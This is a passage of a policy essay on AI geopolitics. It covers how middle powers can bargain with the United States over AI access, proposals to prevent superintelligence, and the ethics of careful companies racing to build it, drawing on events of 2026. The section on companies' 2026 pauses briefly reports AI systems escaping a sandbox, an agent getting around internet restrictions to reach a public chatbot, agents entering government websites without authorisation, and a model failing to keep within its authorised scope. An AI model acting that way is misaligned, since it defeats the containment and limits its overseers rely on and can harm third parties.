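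He also recommends that these states build factories, robots and batteries, and ensure that any nuclear weapons they have can survive a first strike. He doesn't recommend that they develop their own frontier models, because he doubts they could catch up.

Heavy use of AI is the weakest source of leverage on the list. If access were cut off, the supplier would lose some revenue, but the buyer could lose the software its hospitals run on, so the buyer may have more to fear. The US government issued its order in June even though Anthropic had foreign customers.

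The threat to supply China is stronger, but few countries can make it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But its subsidiary in San Diego supplies the light source for those machines, so Washington could retaliate. Davidson admits that the idea is far outside what politicians would currently consider. The example government sells nothing that a chip factory needs, so it would have to rely on data centres, money and diplomacy.

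Davidson hopes access alone might keep middle powers relevant indefinitely. AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies also tend to keep only a small part of the gains. To illustrate with invented figures, if AI added $100 billion of value, AI companies kept a fifth, and three-quarters of the rest went to owners outside the United States, those owners would get $60 billion.

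This is plausible for the next few years, but much less so if superintelligence can design factories and run them with robots, because its owner would no longer need other people's factories. Davidson's figure of 99% applies to a world in which that has happened.

### What an outside option is worth

The mathematician John Nash published a theory in 1950 of how two parties divide the gains from a deal. He started from a few conditions that a fair-minded observer might accept, for instance that the parties waste nothing and that two parties in identical positions get the same. Only one division satisfies all of them. If a deal is worth 100 points in total, the middle power's outside option is worth m and the superpower's is worth s, the middle power's share x is the one that maximises:

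(x − m) × (100 − x − s)

The solution is:

x = m + (100 − m − s) / 2

Each side gets what it could have had without a deal, and they split the rest equally. With invented figures:

| Situation | Middle power's option | Superpower's option | Middle power gets | Superpower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| Credible Chinese alternative | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Superpower has superintelligence | 10 | 85 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

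A credible alternative worth 30 is valuable even though the middle power never uses it. The middle power would also get 45 if allies could lower the superpower's alternative from 40 to 20 by withholding chips.

Superintelligence has the opposite effect. When the superpower can get 85 on its own, cooperation adds only 5 points to what the two sides can get separately, and the middle power gets half of those 5. If the superpower could get more than 90 on its own, there would be nothing to bargain over.

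Signing early doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose the two sides agree on 35 for the middle power and 65 for the superpower, but the superpower could later get 85 without the agreement. It would gain 20 points by leaving, so the agreement lasts only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 20. If the middle power had negotiated 45 instead, the superpower would gain 30 by leaving, and the penalty would have to be greater than 30. Better terms for the middle power are therefore harder to enforce, which is the argument for kill switches, although Davidson considers the similar threat in AI 2040 too fragile.

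### How people actually bargain

Experiments suggest that Nash's formula may give outside options too much influence. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested a rival theory, in which a threat to leave matters only if leaving would be better than the deal on offer. Under this theory, two otherwise equal parties would split 100 points evenly even if one could get 10, 30 or 40 by leaving, because it would get more by staying. If it could get 85 by leaving, it would receive 85 and the other party would get 15.

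Pairs of participants took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and one person in each pair could quit and take a fixed amount. The results fitted the rival theory better than a formula that gives each person the value of their outside option and splits the rest.

On this theory, a government should distinguish between what it would get by leaving the talks and what it can use while they continue. A threat to switch to Chinese AI isn't credible if everyone can see that the American offer is better. But open models already running in the country's hospitals help because they let the government wait for a deal.

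Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich varied what players would get if talks failed, in *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013). Both players knew both amounts. Under Nash's formula, a player whose fallback improves by one point should gain half a point. The players' shares moved in the predicted direction but by much less, and a concern for fairness could explain the gap. A weak state shouldn't count on similar fairness from a superpower, whose negotiators have far more at stake than laboratory volunteers.

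A poor alternative can even be worse than none. *Anchors Weigh More Than Power* (Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) showed this in experiments. When people were selling a used music CD, those with no other offer felt less powerful than those with a poor one, but they asked for more. Across the experiments, negotiators with no alternative got better results than those with a poor one. The poor offer acted as an anchor, a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it. The disadvantage of having a poor offer disappeared when negotiators focused on a different, higher number.

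The participants were individuals bargaining over small amounts, and a ministry with a prepared position may be less easily swayed. Even a weak alternative is still worth keeping, because the country would need it if talks failed. But the finding suggests that the example government should base its opening demand on what its data centre sites are worth to an American company, not on the least it could manage with.

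### Building the promise into superintelligence

Davidson's second stage is meant for the situation shown as 12.5 in the table. He argues that if the United States is on course for total dominance, middle powers should first demand a pause. He expects America may refuse, because pausing would sacrifice a lot if the risk of misalignment is low, and would only postpone the problem. If it does, they should demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In return, they would cooperate economically and not attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war. Their citizens could still become very rich, though their countries would matter much less.

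He also suggests a version in which the system ensures that other countries keep equal access to frontier AI. This would protect their economies as well as their independence.

Davidson's main doubt is about the irrevocable handover to AI described earlier, because the promise binds the United States only if Americans can never undo that handover.

The promise would also be very hard to verify. Even if inspectors watched the training run and confirmed that the finished model refuses to attack anyone, they would still need to know whether American soldiers, officials and other AI systems could together disable or replace it. Davidson compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war.

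He thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, with no clear moment at which people lose the ability to take power back. But middle powers don't have a binding guarantee while people can still take power back, and any mistake in the system's values is permanent once they can't. Going slowly gives people more time to find mistakes, but they still have to choose between a binding guarantee and the ability to correct mistakes.

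Weaker versions may still be worth having. If the United States had to retrain its military AI before it could attack an ally, the retraining would take time and somebody might leak it. Davidson wants middle powers to start making such demands now. They could ask to see the documents that specify how AI in the US government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

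Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits he is biased, thinks stronger middle powers could be good for everyone. Some of them look like sturdier democracies than the United States. Middle powers would want the United States to stay democratic, because they expect a democracy to be a better ally, and they would want several AI companies to keep competing for their business. They might also press both superpowers to slow down.

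### The argument for prevention instead

Conjecture, an AI safety company, thinks middle powers should use their leverage to stop the development of superintelligence. In its model of the race, AI eventually does most of the work of improving AI. The country with the best systems then improves them fastest, so its lead can only grow. Unless governments coordinate, the race ends with one superpower able to defeat everyone else, people losing control of AI, or a major war that the losing side starts while it still can.

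Conjecture calls it the "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a disastrous war, and then treat its ally decently when the ally has no way to object. With invented chances of 50%, 70%, 80% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps go well, the wager succeeds about 17% of the time:

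0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

The bargaining Davidson recommends mostly improves the last figure. Raising it from 60% to 90% brings the overall chance of success to only 25%. Every other outcome is counted as a failure here, which is too harsh if the rival superpower might also behave decently. Prevention is the better plan only if it is more likely to succeed, or if its success would be worth enough more to make up for a lower chance.

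The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. If progress levels off before then, Conjecture accepts that the future is much harder to predict. In that case, no one would gain an unbeatable lead so quickly, and a good access agreement could be useful for decades.

As an alternative, Conjecture has designed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would work by making dangerous AI research increasingly expensive:

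1. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. They agree in advance which kinds of research cross a line and what penalty follows. Penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. Members act together, so that no single country takes all the retaliation.
3. In extreme cases, they treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

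The agreement would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. Conjecture hopes that one superpower would eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

The inspection rules could come from MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but that proposal relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI argues elsewhere that a halt can work without every country, provided the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would give a coalition much of this control, and without them it would have little to withhold.

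The population threshold is also harder to reach than it looks. The 20 countries behind the September Call have about 6% of the world's people, and the rest of the EU would bring that to roughly 9%. With the whole EU they would pass the output threshold, but to meet the population threshold they would still need India, which didn't sign even the Call, or several other very populous countries.

Members would also bear the burden early. The example government would have to restrict the American AI services that its banks and hospitals use, years before it knew whether the coalition would grow. If a superpower thought it was close to total dominance, it might tolerate any embargo. Conjecture concedes this and says the agreement may need more extreme measures if it is reached late.

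The right of self-defence is the most dangerous part. MIRI's *Summary* describes a similar last resort, in which states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence. Such a threat is more believable from a coalition that includes both superpowers. Middle powers that threatened American data centres would be threatening the country that many of them rely on for defence.

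Prevention and bargaining also depend on the same leverage. If Japan promises America a steady supply of chip-making materials in return for access, it can't also withhold them to enforce a halt. Countries with something essential to sell therefore have to choose early between the two. The example government faces less of a choice, and could sign an access contract that lets it leave without penalty if a serious coalition forms.

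### Advice for an uncertain future

Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, advise governments to prepare for more than one future. They think the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones. They combine these two variables into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

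In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leading companies are far ahead. They learn to stop competitors from copying their models, and the United States is able and motivated to ration access to the best ones. A middle power's best hope may then be to hold a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. The Carnegie researchers think such leverage is useful in almost every future and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. If the gap between companies stays small, the example government can buy from several suppliers, and it has more to gain from teaching its hospitals to use AI well than from building leverage.

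The advice to make something essential draws on the example of Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the 1980s. But Taiwan took decades to become indispensable, so the advice is excellent for countries that already make something essential and much less useful for those that would have to start now.

Chatham House offers middle powers four approaches. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with one another, or hedge by combining several suppliers. It advises countries that align to practise "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, understanding what they are giving up, watching for risks and keeping a way out. The United Arab Emirates did well from alignment because it could offer money, energy and a useful location in exchange. An aligned country still depends on one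 superpower staying willing to supply it.

Hedging among American, European and Chinese suppliers reduces that risk, but making their systems work together takes skilled staff, and all three suppliers may become suspicious. Countries also have to keep the specialised companies they have. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss for the UK.

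Brookings wants middle powers to preserve their choice between the United States and China. In the bargaining example, having that choice raises a state's outside option from 10 to 30.

LaForge and Orr propose a joint market for tested and audited AI products, in which countries would bargain collectively for safety rather than supply. According to PYMNTS, its members could include India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil as well as EU states. LaForge and Orr also want these governments to share testing facilities and agree on red lines for frontier AI in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. The EU already has some experience of setting rules for frontier AI companies, and Astralis Foundation credits its AI Act with the first binding ones.

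The plan to exclude companies from a joint market unless they accept tests suits a country like the one in the example because members need customers, not chip factories. But a company can refuse the tests and leave. The threat of exclusion works only if the joint market is worth more to the company than the tests cost, and if members can manage without its products for a while. The plan also doesn't cover systems that a company builds and uses internally but never sells.

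### What governments did in 2026

In June, the US government ordered that foreigners be cut off from Anthropic's models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recount that it also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and that it later lifted both restrictions. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), also published in June, describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity and advises them to work together.

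In Europe, the debate was largely about how much to build at home. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compared computing power to the essential supplies a country keeps in reserve, and said a state should know who controls it and what happens if access ends. She insisted this had nothing to do with racing for frontier AI. The European AI Forum, an industry group, went further, asking the European Commission to triple public investment in European models, which would presumably benefit its own members, and to press Washington to change course. A memo summarised by Uppsala University (2026) proposes a multinational partnership to build competitive frontier models, so that mid-sized economies do not have to choose between dependence and falling behind.

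Both superpowers also built blocs. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on AI supply chains, and China inspired the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which promotes open models and a wider say in global standards. According to Business Standard, Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join the American group, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became one of the Chinese body's 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and has signed an investment deal of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia. Chinese investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

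Other countries are hedging more quietly. Indonesia joined the Chinese organisation but wants to work with both sides, and Singapore, where Anthropic is opening an office, is considering membership. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips, and its AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model. The Tribune reports that India belongs to Pax Silica and has stayed out of the Chinese organisation.

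Kazakhstan shows that a country with something both sides want can belong to both blocs for now, but this may not last. The US State Department has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantial part in a competing project, and Kazakhstan has not yet faced a US ultimatum.

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" was a different kind of effort. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September. The 22 original signatories came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. Their text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

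- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

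Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and sets no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the signatories did not explicitly ask for a slowdown.

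More than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call by the end of October. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. The absence of Japan and South Korea matters most for bargaining because both are important to the chip industry. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did promise to lead work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House.

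Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable. That is a good argument for enforcing those laws while also pursuing an agreement, but the example government's courts have jurisdiction over few AI developers.

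France hosted a follow-up in November. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, five of which had signed in September, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits for risk, and the French group CeSIA said the text was too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign.

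Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Small agreements like this may improve a country's bargaining position more than another declaration would if they lead to shared computers that keep working during a cut-off. The two autumn declarations asked the superpowers for a good deal but did not make refusing any worse for them.

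### A checklist for the bargain

**What to ask for**

- The same models as American customers, at the same time and on the same terms, at least for hospitals, banks and cyber defence.
- A short written list of the grounds on which anyone may suspend access, with several months' notice except in an emergency.
- The right to keep running the last approved version inside the country if new versions stop arriving.
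- Test results for each model, and permission for the country's own experts to check them.

**What to offer**

- Data centre sites with power and quick permits, ideally in stages, so that the country doesn't hand over everything before it gets anything.
- Inspectors and testing laboratories that both superpowers might trust.
- Entry to a joint market with other middle powers, on condition that products pass safety tests.
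- Chips, materials or machines, for the few countries that have them. They should first decide whether they may need to withhold these to support a halt.

**What makes a promise enforceable**

- The US government signs it as well as the company. A company's promise is worth little if Washington can order the company to break it.
- Breaking it would cost the other side more than it would gain, including after its technology has improved. Officials should repeat this estimate with every major new model.
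- The country can detect a breach. It should regularly run the same tests as a partner in the United States, in case it is getting a weaker model.
- The country can respond within days and without anyone's permission. Chatham House recommends reserving money and negotiating with a second supplier beforehand.

**What shows that the bargain is failing**

- New models reach American customers months earlier, and the delay grows.
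- The supplier replaces what the country provides, for instance by building its own sites elsewhere.
- Each renewal is shorter or adds new grounds for suspension.
- A trial switch to the backup supplier fails, or officials keep postponing the trial.
- Washington tells the country to leave other partnerships without offering a firmer guarantee in return.

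## Building superintelligence oneself in order to steer it

People with enough money and talent can try to build superintelligence before anyone less careful does, so that they can make the decisions themselves. Several of the leading AI companies started this way. A government that bargains with an AI company, by contrast, can only ask for a say in what the company does.

### From OpenAI's founding to Anthropic's bet

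In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly keep developing AI, and he thought that if so, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. The founders soon began to worry about each other. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts that in 2017 two of them told Musk the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator "if he chose to".

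In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. People later founded new companies that were each supposed to be the careful one. By 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, had left to start Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after complaining that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

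Anthropic has made the argument most openly. It presents its work as a gamble that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have careful companies among the leaders than to leave the lead to careless ones. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, who quotes this passage, replies that the real danger is the rich and powerful keeping the technology to themselves. In January 2026 Amodei still called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

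Amodei says Anthropic's plan, which he calls a "Race to the Top", was to show that a careful practice was possible, so that competition for staff and customers would push rivals to copy it. He says the plan was never to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When candidates accept a job because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to good practice and one to superintelligence, and draws others into both.

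Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended "successful-but-careful" AI projects in 2023. He argued that a company with a lead of several months could use its first roughly human-level systems to do alignment research and to demonstrate dangers convincingly. He expected that adding one more company would speed up AI only slightly. He granted that the world would be better if few people reasoned like this, but thought this wasn't achievable, because most of those pushing AI forward don't worry about extinction at all.

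Karnofsky also called this the trickiest of his proposals and the one with the most potential for harm. Outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a company's leaders will behave well, and until AI is dangerous there is always a reason to move fast and raise money now to do good later. When he made the argument, Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, but he mentioned her large stake in the company only after a reader asked about it.

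### What a careful newcomer changes

A careful company reduces the danger if it takes the lead from a careless one. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer leads and 45% if a careless one does. Suppose also that a new careful company would raise the chance of a careful developer leading from 20% to 35%.

Without the new company: 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 45% = 40%

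With the new company: 0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 45% = 36.25%

The newcomer cuts the risk by 3.75 points, but it also adds a competitor, which makes the others hurry. Entering is worthwhile only if the extra competition raises the risk by less than 3.75 points. That margin is small enough that if the pressure raised the risk under a careless leader from 45% to 51% and changed nothing else, the gain would disappear.

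The calculation also depends on the founders being as careful as they say they are. If there is a 40% chance that they turn out as careless as everyone else, the expected gain falls to 2.25 points. I expect most founders would underestimate that chance, since the people who started each of the companies above were also sure of their own intentions.

It also matters whether others would in fact build superintelligence "regardless". If governments had a 20% chance of stopping everyone, the risk without the newcomer would be 32%. The newcomer would then do net harm if its existence cut that chance below about 12%, for instance because politicians came to believe that responsible people were in charge.

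### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus s, and the fastest team wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, meaning how much the team would hate to lose.

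Suppose all the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It prefers to stay behind as long as:

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore takes precautions only up to Δ / e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If the second team thought a safe win by the leader was worth 0.6, e would be 0.4 and the chance would rise to 50%. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival was in effect a promise of low enmity, so it would have mattered if the company had been in second place.

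More teams can raise the danger because they tend to shrink the lead. If abilities are drawn randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67%, 75% and 83%. Going from two teams to three adds eight percentage points, more than twice the increase the careful newcomer could make up for in the example above.

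The more surprising finding is that knowledge can also increase the danger. If the two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, neither can tell when reducing safety further would put it ahead. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model leaves out agreements between teams and the customers and staff that Amodei says companies gain by being careful. The model still gives some guidance on what companies should reveal. Knowing that a rival takes precautions makes it easier to take them oneself, while knowing that the rival is one step behind may make it harder. OpenAI plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes as the company's closest approximation of a model's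 IQ. Publishing it could help regulators set thresholds, but every competitor would also learn how far it has to go.

### The chemist and his replacement

Suppose the sums come out in favour of building. Some philosophers would still say that this doesn't settle whether a person should do it.

Bernard Williams gave the classic case in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would apparently tell George to accept and think the answer fairly obvious.

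Williams objected that this reasoning gives too little weight to George himself. It treats his opposition to these weapons, one of the commitments his life is built on, as one more preference to weigh against other people's. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as distinct from what others will do if we don't. In his view, it is an attack on George's integrity to ask him to drop his convictions whenever somebody worse would take the job.

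Jonathan Glover responded in a 1975 paper on the excuse that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it". He took the excuse more seriously than Williams did, and worried that refusal can become too much concern for keeping one's own hands clean while other people suffer for it. But he also used an example to show how the excuse fails. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. Feeling guilty, they switch to each taking a single bean from every one of a hundred bowls. No bandit now takes a noticeable amount from anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Similarly, each AI company may be right when it says that the race would go on without it, even though the companies together create the race.

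On a stricter view, people's responsibility for a harm hardly depends on how much difference they made to it. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in a collective wrong share responsibility for it, as the crews who bombed Dresden did, even though the city would still have burned if any one plane had been absent. The founder of a careful AI company could accept this view and still go ahead, but would then owe something for the harm the industry does, even if the company had reduced that harm.

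The analogy with George makes AI companies look better than they should in two ways. George would fill a vacancy, whereas the founder of an AI company adds a laboratory to those already running. George is also the better choice for his job because he would do the work half-heartedly, but a careful AI company has to do the work better than its rivals in order to lead.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely, or whether billions of dollars in pay change the answer. He is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. I find this the most useful of the moral replies, because outsiders can check whether a company is fulfilling that duty. Amodei's November proposals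 are some evidence that Anthropic is. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants authorities to be able to stop companies from training, internally using or selling dangerous models, and wants companies to stay liable for carelessness even when they follow the rules. But he has also called a pause undesirable, and Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want one that bound everybody.

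### What the careful companies did in 2026

The argument needs careful companies to slow down when it counts, and 2026 put that to a partial test.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

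The change is consistent with the replacement argument, since a careful company that pauses without a lead may only let a careless one win the race. But the model above predicts the fewest precautions when the race is close, so Anthropic withdrew the promise for the case in which people would most want it. The company had also written the pledge itself and could rewrite it at will, which is a reason to discount every voluntary commitment made since, including the good ones.

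Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI stopped frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and agents entered government websites without authorisation. According to the same article, it was unclear two months later whether the second pause was still in force.

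In September Altman talked to staff about a pause coordinated with other laboratories. Safety may not have been the only reason, since a company short of computing power gives up less by training less. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan.

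Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than a pause in training, because AI companies earn money from releases. However, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so customers waited a few weeks longer and got a newer model. Whether the delay was caution depends on whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, and outsiders have little besides the company's own account to judge by.

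All of OpenAI's pauses came after something went wrong. They show that its leaders will stop for a while after a frightening incident, but they might not survive one caused by superintelligence.

### The pledges after "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed pacing AI development before the next incident occurs. He said this meant taking the time to make each model safe, not halting training, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic immediately committed to his first step, access for outside evaluators. To keep China from overtaking in the meantime, he backed chip restrictions and better protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

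Altman promised evaluators the same access that day, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the Race to the Top. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay's direction and said the details needed work. Musk endorsed it too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. Holding back releases would leave the most dangerous systems running inside the companies.

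Anthropic brought in the evaluator METR in October. Mowshowitz thinks it is valuable that both companies let evaluators in, but that they give less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

On 30 November Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by then. Mynavi News reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over a hundred more. Small-scale research continued. According to The Straits Times, the delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, this is the clearest case so far of a leading company slowing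 down without an accident forcing it to.

It is still six weeks. Earlier in November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and sold shares to the public for the first time. The company has since paused general releases of new frontier models, but it now has to reassure shareholders as well as the public, which is relevant to judging its restraint.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve its successors would cause only a short delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, so the waits would postpone it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Even that is too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If the old model makes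 research 1.9 times as fast as people alone could, and the new one 2.1 times, then two weeks with the old model set the company back by about 1.3 days.

The wait does give people two weeks to study a new model before it starts shaping the next one, and extending an existing wait may be easier than introducing one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but only as a law that applies to everyone. Häggström objects that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever competitors do. Amodei denies that he is on that course, and much of their dispute is about whether he is.

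OpenAI published its own essay the same day. It wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before models pass each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and thinks every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Webtekno notes that OpenAI does not propose anyone in the essay to enforce the limits, and that its chief scientist concedes perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

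So the careful companies have given up weeks and some revenue, but none has yet given up its place in the race. We can't tell from the record whether one would, or how the others would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

### Saving the lead for the end

Supporters of building reply that the important pause comes later. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a plan much like Greenblatt's Plan C, for use if nobody manages to stop the race. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time doing alignment research on systems close to superintelligence, because these teach them more than weaker systems could. They would then release the result just before a careless rival catches up. Alexander admits this is dangerous, and he still wants people to work as hard as they can for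 a global pause.

Alexander argues against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that careful companies should stop now and their employees should quit, whether or not the race continues without them. He thinks this throws away the backup plan for an infinitesimal increase, if any, in the chance of a global pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that someone helping to make a thing that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop, unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Alexander's plan with the boasts of people who openly want America to dominate AI. He says the two are very different in tone, but both amount to "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. A foreign government has no way to tell them apart and may respond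 to both by racing.

The plan also needs a lead over competitors. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month when it needs to use it. The autumn's releases fit that estimate. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's newest model equalled Anthropic's on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. The two companies have no agreement to pause together, but if they did, what would matter is their joint lead over everyone else, which might be longer.

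Outsiders can't tell a company that intends to use its lead to stop later from one that doesn't, because both train as fast as they can and promise to stop later. Alexander's defence therefore makes the evidence of 2026 less damaging to the companies, but it also leaves very little that could count against them before it is too late. The companies could fix this by saying now what would make them stop and giving someone else the power to enforce that commitment.

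### Staying, speaking out or resigning

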